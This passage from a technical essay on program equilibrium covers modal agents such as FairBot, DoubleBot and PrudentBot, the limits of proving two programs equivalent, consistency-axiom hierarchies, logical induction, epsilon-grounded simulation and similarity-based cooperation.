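3. For DoubleBot, PA+1 would have to prove ¬□□⊥, which amounts to its own consistency. It can't, so DoubleBot fails the test and PrudentBot defects.
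4. Since PrudentBot defects, PA has no proof that it cooperates. DoubleBot therefore defects too, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

A program can read this off a single model, because match outcomes contain no variables. Number the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and draw arrows from each world to all lower ones. The table shows each agent's move at each world, with C for cooperation and D for defection. (These values come from applying the formulas directly, not from a published table.)

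| Move | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against a defector | C | D | D | D | D |
| DoubleBot against a defector | C | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DoubleBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| DoubleBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | D |

The last column gives the actual move, because a formula without variables is true of arithmetic exactly when it holds from some world onward. PA proves a move if the move is the same across the whole row, and PA+1 proves it if the move is the same from world 1 onward. Against a defector, FairBot defects from world 1 onward, but DoubleBot still cooperates in world 1.

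### How an opponent can separate equivalent rules

FairBot and DoubleBot are different agents even though their rules agree for every Q. For FairBot, Q means that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, while for DoubleBot it means that the opponent cooperates with DoubleBot. An opponent that analyzes their code can make one statement true and the other false, and the agents then move differently. PrudentBot does this, although it wasn't designed to separate them. More generally, according to Barasz and colleagues, if two modal agents ever act differently against a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

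Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates exactly if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so for each opponent, PA proves that the two make the same move. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents treat it as they treat FairBot.

Now change JustBot's condition to □□F. (This variant is not in their paper.) The new agent makes the same move as FairBot against every opponent, since □F and □□F always agree in truth. But PA can't prove this for every opponent, and PrudentBot takes advantage:

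1. PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. It therefore proves □□F for this match, which means that the variant cooperates, so the variant passes PrudentBot's first test.
2. Against a defector, the variant cooperates exactly if □□⊥. As with DoubleBot, PA+1 can't rule this out, so the variant fails the second test.
3. PrudentBot defects and gets 3. The variant cooperates, as FairBot would, and gets 0.

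FairBot gets 2 against the same opponent. The variant gets less because modal opponents respond to what they can prove about an agent, and they may not be able to prove the same things about two agents that are actually the same.

### Is there only one FairBot?

*Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether FairBot is the only agent of its kind, because the same rule had reappeared in three forms. It considers agents whose formula mentions only Q and no third parties, and asks whether any such agent that cooperates with itself and that no opponent can exploit must have a rule provably equivalent to □Q.

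A commenter who worked on this with the language model Claude found that both kinds of sameness can be computed for rules of modal depth 1, where no box appears inside another. Every such rule is a combination of □Q, □¬Q and □⊥. The comment doesn't include a derivation, but the cases are easy to check. PA may prove only Q, only ¬Q, neither, or (if it is inconsistent) everything. A rule assigns one of two moves to each of these four cases, so there are 16 rules up to provable equivalence.

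An unexploitable agent must defect when PA proves only ¬Q, since the opponent then defects. It must also defect when PA proves neither, because the opponent might be one that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. Two cases remain open, which leaves four rules:

| Rule | When the agent actually cooperates | Move against itself |
|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | Never | Defects |
| □⊥ | Never | Defects |
| □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ | When PA proves Q | Defects |
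| □Q | When PA proves Q | Cooperates |

GL distinguishes all four rules, while GLS proves the first two equivalent and the last two equivalent. The third rule is FairBot's with the added condition that PA is consistent, which is true. With this condition, the agent can't cooperate with itself, because a proof that it cooperates would also prove PA's consistency. The rule is the simplest member of a family that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot. Later members require more and more consistency statements, and any modal agent that defects against a defector reaches mutual cooperation with at most finitely many of them.

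The answer is no at depth 2, because DoubleBot is a counterexample. It cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem. No agent can exploit it, because applying PA's soundness twice leads from □□Q to Q. The commenter also lists the rules with three or more boxes before Q, and the FairBot that reasons in PA+1.

The counterexample rules with extra boxes are all true exactly when □Q is true, so they would count as one FairBot if we required only actual equivalence of rules. The PA+1 version would still be different, because it also cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is provable in PA+1 but not in PA.

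A reply under the post pointed out that PA+1 can't prove DoubleBot unexploitable, since it can't prove that DoubleBot defects against a defector. Requiring agents to be provably unexploitable in PA+1 would therefore exclude DoubleBot, but it would also exclude FairBot. Against an opponent that cooperates exactly if □□⊥, FairBot cooperates exactly if □□□⊥. At world 2 of the model above, □□□⊥ is true and □□⊥ is false, so PA+1 can't rule out that FairBot cooperates while the opponent defects.

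### Richer rules

Sameness remains computable for some extensions of the formulas. Agents that reason in two theories fall under the bimodal logics discussed earlier, many of which are decidable. Pakhomov studied GLP, a logic with an infinite sequence of boxes for increasingly strong kinds of provability. GLP is decidable and PSPACE-complete. For formulas without variables, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of boxes, but it is again PSPACE-complete when the number is unlimited.

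Quantifiers are a greater obstacle. Barasz and colleagues suggest studying an agent that cooperates if some formal system proves both that the opponent cooperates and that it is unexploitable, given the consistency of another system. "Unexploitable" refers to all possible opponents, which a formula about finitely many matches can't express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two results about logics that can express such general statements. Volodya Shavrukov proved in 1997 that adding quantifiers over sentences to GL makes the set of arithmetically valid formulas undecidable. Valery Vardanyan had shown in 1986 that if the quantifiers range over numbers instead, no program can even list exactly the formulas that PA proves under every arithmetical interpretation. Neither result settles the case of this agent, and Barasz and colleagues leave open whether there is a tractable way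 to study agents with quantifiers.

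## What can be done about copies that no proof reaches?

To do well against copies it can't recognize, an agent needs either better axioms or a way to manage without a proof of sameness.

A good test case is `f_pa`, the copy of `f` that acts differently only if PA is inconsistent. In a single match, PA can check the one input that `f_pa` receives, so a harder case is `fair_oracle`. This program uses a halting oracle to check whether PA proves 0 = 1, defects if so, and otherwise runs `fairbot`. As before, `fair_oracle` cooperates with `fairbot`, which defects.

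### Adding consistency axioms

An agent that reasons in PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it recognizes `f_pa`. For the same reason, a FairBot that reasons in PA+1 cooperates with `fair_oracle`. But the agent misses a copy that looks for contradictions in PA+1. An agent that reasons in PA+2 recognizes that copy but misses one that looks for contradictions in PA+2. The union of all these theories is PA+ω, which recognizes every copy in the series. But a program can list the axioms of PA+ω too, so there is also a copy that looks for contradictions in PA+ω. To recognize it, the agent needs another axiom, which gives PA+ω+1.

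Turing (1938) proved in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* that for every true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", some sequence of this kind proves the statement by step ω+1. If PA proves that two policies always halt, the claim that they agree on every input has this form. So it seems that every such copy can be proved equivalent this way, even `f_zfc`, which searches for contradictions in ZFC.

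The catch lies in how the agent writes down the axiom for step ω+1. To state that PA+ω is consistent, it needs a program that lists the axioms of PA+ω. Many programs produce the same list, and PA can't always prove that they do. Turing's proof chooses the program to suit the statement. Adapted to `f_zfc`, it runs as follows:

1. Write a program L that lists the axioms of PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Before each new theory, L checks one more number to see whether it encodes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1.
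2. If L finds such a proof, it switches to a theory that has its own consistency as an axiom. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that theory is inconsistent.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, the theory that L lists is inconsistent.
4. The axiom for step ω+1 states that the theory L lists is consistent. Together with step 3 it yields Con(ZFC), and therefore that `f_zfc` is the same as `f`.

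If ZFC is consistent, L never switches and lists exactly the axioms of PA+ω. But nobody can know that without already knowing that ZFC is consistent. Walsh (2021) writes in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that the proof does not use the earlier consistency axioms, because the description of the theory already encodes the truth of the statement. Turing saw this too and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value".

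*Truth and Turing* explains that the construction is mechanical and works for false statements as well as true ones. If M halts after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, `f_watch` is not a copy of `f`, but the construction still gives a sequence that "proves" it is, because L eventually switches and the resulting theory is inconsistent. An agent that accepted every sequence of this kind would conclude that every always-halting policy is a copy. To accept only the sequences whose conclusions are true, it would have to know beforehand which policies are copies.

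Fixing one sequence in advance avoids this, but the theorem then no longer applies. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that no single such sequence proves every true statement of Turing's form, because a computer could then list all of those truths, which is impossible. If ZFC proves all the axioms in the sequence, as it does for PA+ω with the ordinary listing, the agent still misses `f_zfc`, since otherwise ZFC would prove its own consistency.

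Consistency axioms don't help at all with `f_goodstein`, the copy that runs a Goodstein sequence first. If true axioms of this type were enough to prove that all these sequences end, PA alone would prove that some program for computing their lengths always halts, and the lengths grow too fast for that. Turing hoped to extend the theorem to claims about halting. Solomon Feferman did so in 1962 by adding a stronger principle at each step, called uniform reflection. For every formula φ it states:

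for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

Adding uniform reflection to PA once is enough for `f_goodstein`. PA proves that, for each n, there is a PA proof that the Goodstein sequence starting from n ends, and uniform reflection turns this into the statement that every Goodstein sequence ends.

Feferman showed that every true statement of arithmetic has a proof in some sequence of this kind. Pakhomov and colleagues worked out how long the sequences must be. Their result implies that length ω+1 is enough to prove any true claim that two programs are equivalent, even if both run forever on some inputs. But the sequences again depend on specially chosen descriptions. According to Walsh, uniform reflection along certain single endless paths also proves every arithmetical truth, but identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

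Turing described mathematics as a combination of ingenuity, which a machine can replace with a long search, and intuition, which here means judging that a sequence is genuine. A programmer who trusts PA can make that judgment for Con(PA) and add it to PA as an axiom. This deals with `f_pa`, but someone has to judge whether each further axiom can be trusted.

### Assigning a probability instead

An agent that can't prove a statement could still estimate how likely it is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities at each time step, while a theorem prover works through the consequences of a theory such as PA. The paper treats the probability of φ as the market price of a share that is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. A sequence of prices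 is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

If PA proves neither φ nor its negation, the price of φ converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Let φ be the statement that `f_pa` is the same as `f`. The following trader keeps its price from falling to 0:

1. The trader starts with 1 dollar, and spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2.
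2. It spends 25 cents on another share when the price falls below 1/4, and so on, always using half of what is left.
3. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect more and more shares for less than a dollar in total.
4. PA never refutes φ, so it always remains possible that every share is worth a dollar. The possible profit would have no limit, which the definition of a logical inductor forbids.

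The same strategy applied to the negation keeps the price of φ from reaching 1.

PA proves neither φ nor its negation, so it never settles what shares in them are worth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts logical induction with a market that pays out only when a proof is found. Prices in that market would reflect provability, and shares in φ and in its negation would never pay anything. In a logical inductor, the prices of the two shares add up to 1 in the limit.

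The theorem places the limiting probability of φ between 0 and 1 but does little to narrow that range. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit is at least C · 2^(−κ), where κ is the length of the shortest program that prints φ and C is a positive constant, but they note that the limit for PA's consistency need not be particularly high. The limit for φ may therefore fall below the thresholds calculated earlier for taking one box (1 in 1,000) or cooperating (1 in 2). Two agents with different logical inductors may also reach different limits and make different choices against the same copy.

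Logical induction does much better with copies that can be proved equivalent to the original, but only by a proof too long to find. For any computable function F, however fast it grows, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the statement that PA has no contradiction with at most F(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. A logical inductor therefore learns to expect that a series of copies like `f_capped`, with larger and larger caps, will behave like the original, long before it could prove this for each one. The same holds for copies that look for short contradictions in ZFC. But this result describes only the long run. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its probabilities are changed on finitely many days, so the theorem gives no guarantee about a copy that the agent meets on day 23.

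Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their algorithm doesn't make decisions. An agent could use it by estimating the probability of each outcome given each of its own actions:

P(φ given ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ).

This works well when ψ is an axiom. Given Con(PA), the probability that `f_pa` is a copy approaches 1, as it should for an agent reasoning in PA+1. It is riskier when ψ is the agent's own action. If the agent is almost certain that it will take both boxes, the probability of taking one is close to 0, and tiny errors in the ratio's numerator or denominator can make the result almost anything.

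In 2010, commenters on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* discussed replacing proofs with probabilities. One hoped to judge a probability function by how much probability it gives to false statements, but a function that does well on this measure can still mislead the agent with true implications, as in the earlier example. A commenter replied that they doubted the approach could provably work without too many assumptions about the function. Logical induction provides such guarantees for beliefs, but not for the choices an agent bases on them.

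### Running the other program

Instead of looking for a proof that its opponent cooperates, a program could simply run the opponent and copy its move, but two programs that did this would call each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld published a fix in 2019, the ε-grounded FairBot:

```
def eps_fairbot(opponent):
    with probability epsilon: return cooperate
    return opponent(eps_fairbot)
```

When two of these play each other, each call has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chance that the chain is still going after k calls is (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks toward 0, so the programs halt with probability 1. If ε is 0.01, a run takes about 100 calls on average and more than 1,000 about once in 23,000 runs. The last call returns "cooperate" and the earlier ones copy it, so both players cooperate.

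`eps_fairbot` needs no proof that its opponent is a copy, because it relies only on what the opponent returns. If someone rewrites it to first check whether its input encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1, the new version finds no such proof and carries on as before. `eps_fairbot` also succeeds against `fair_oracle` if it has an oracle to run `fair_oracle` with. `fair_oracle` cooperates, `eps_fairbot` copies that move, and both get 2.

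This method is limited by running time instead. A copy that runs a Goodstein sequence before it answers defeats `eps_fairbot` in practice, since simulating the copy means running the sequence. If the opponent never halts, `eps_fairbot` usually doesn't either. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) therefore assumes that all programs halt or that the game has a default move, such as defection, for those that don't.

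A similar rule works in Newcomb's problem (this variant is not Oesterheld's). The agent takes one box with probability ε, and otherwise runs `agent2()` and returns the same action. If `agent2()` runs a useless search and then calls `agent()`, the chain of calls always ends with one box, and the agent gets 1,000,000 without proving anything. The search may run about 1/ε times. If the predictor is unrelated to the agent and forecasts one-boxing, the agent copies the forecast and gives up the 1,000 in the first box.

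`eps_fairbot` is slightly exploitable. An unconditional defector gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε. If ε is below 1/2, the defector would do better by cooperating, which gets 2. But against a defector, `eps_fairbot` averages only 1 − ε, while a FairBot with sound axioms gets 1.

In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan raised two further objections. The first was that the programs waste time calling each other, whereas the length of FairBot's proof doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld answered that a compiler could recognize the pattern and skip the calls, which amounts to a very limited proof search. The second was that `eps_fairbot`, like FairBot, cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld was less sure that this is a mistake, because the other player might have chosen at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program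 that checks how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. In that case, defecting could lower one's payoff.

### Simulation meets proof

A player who submits `eps_fairbot` may face one who submitted a proof-based program. Oesterheld showed that `eps_fairbot` and FairBot cooperate. Let a say that `eps_fairbot` cooperates with FairBot, and b that FairBot cooperates in return:

1. □a → b, by FairBot's code.
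2. b → a, because `eps_fairbot` either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move.
3. □a → a, from steps 1 and 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and so does `eps_fairbot`.

Step 2 explains why Oesterheld compares playing against `eps_fairbot` to playing against a copy. If FairBot cooperates, its opponent certainly does too. The argument also works for a FairBot that uses ZFC, since ZFC can prove the same steps.

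Another proof-based program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against `eps_fairbot`, that proof is step 2 with CIMCIC in FairBot's place, so it doesn't require Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot needs a change because `eps_fairbot` cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε, which fails PrudentBot's second test. Oesterheld's version requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and `eps_fairbot` cooperates only with probability ε.

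PA can handle these probabilities because the random choice can be an input. If ε is 1/128, `eps_fairbot` can read a string of random bits and cooperate outright when the first seven are all 0. The proofs then only have to cover two cases: strings that begin with seven 0s and strings that don't.

### Proofs from someone else

In a comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev suggested that a "listener" might be more realistic than an agent that searches for proofs. A listener accepts proofs that others have found, for instance in books on game theory. This takes far less work, because a listener reads one proof instead of going through every string within its budget.

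A listener can therefore use a much larger budget. For `f_capped` with N = 10¹⁴, it could check a proof many times longer than the searching agent's budget, but with N = 10^(10^100), the proof would still be too long to read. For `f_pa` there is no PA proof to send, and a listener that reasons in PA wouldn't be convinced by a ZFC proof. To use one, it would have to accept new axioms from the sender, who might be wrong or hostile.

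Valid proofs can mislead a listener too. The following example, which does not appear in the comments, applies Löb's theorem to Slepnev's suggestion. In the original version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the sender looks for a proof of S, the statement that `agent()==1` implies `world()==0`. If the sender finds a proof, it sends only that proof and the easy theorem that `agent()==2` implies `world()==1000`.

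1. If S has a proof, the listener receives both theorems, picks the larger payoff and returns 2.
2. Then `agent()==1` is false, so S is true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, it proves S.

The sender finds the proof, and the listener takes both boxes and gets 1,000. If the listener also searched for proofs, it would find the easy theorem that taking one box yields 1,000,000, and the trick would fail. In `world2()`, however, that theorem depends on the equation `agent2()==agent()`, so a listener that can't prove the equation can't protect itself this way.

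### Measuring similarity

An agent may not need to know that another program is exactly the same as itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player submits a policy, and before moving, each policy receives only a single number indicating how different the two policies are.

In the simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold, and the player cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player then lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the distance becomes 0.1, so that player cooperates 80% of the time and its opponent 90%. The player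 gains 1 whenever it defects and loses 3 whenever its opponent does. On average it gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so the change leaves it worse off. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, for example if both thresholds are 0.

How such agents treat `f_pa` depends on who measures the difference and how. Running `f_pa` and `f` on a sample of inputs gives a difference of 0 without any proof. The same test gives 0 for an `f_watch` that departs from `f` only from input 10¹⁰⁰ onward, but this does no harm in a game with ordinary inputs. The test could also give 0 for a program that acts like `f` everywhere except in the current game, where it defects, and that would be a real problem. In the paper, the difference therefore reflects how similarly the two policies make the present decision.

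The paper also proves that a suitable measure can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. The proof uses a measure that is 0 if a player's opponent submits exactly the intended policy and 1 otherwise. Policies here are mathematical functions, not texts, so this measure tests for actual sameness. By Rice's theorem, no computer can carry out this test for arbitrary programs. At the other extreme, a measure that always returns the same number adds no equilibria to those of the original game, so the players defect again.

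Between these extremes, the paper suggests that a mediator might supply the number, or that the players might see that their policies come from the same code base. It also reports experiments with machine-learned policies that took turns adapting to each other. Policies that started random generally ended up defecting. When the experimenters first trained the policies to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated policies, the trained policies reached partial cooperation.
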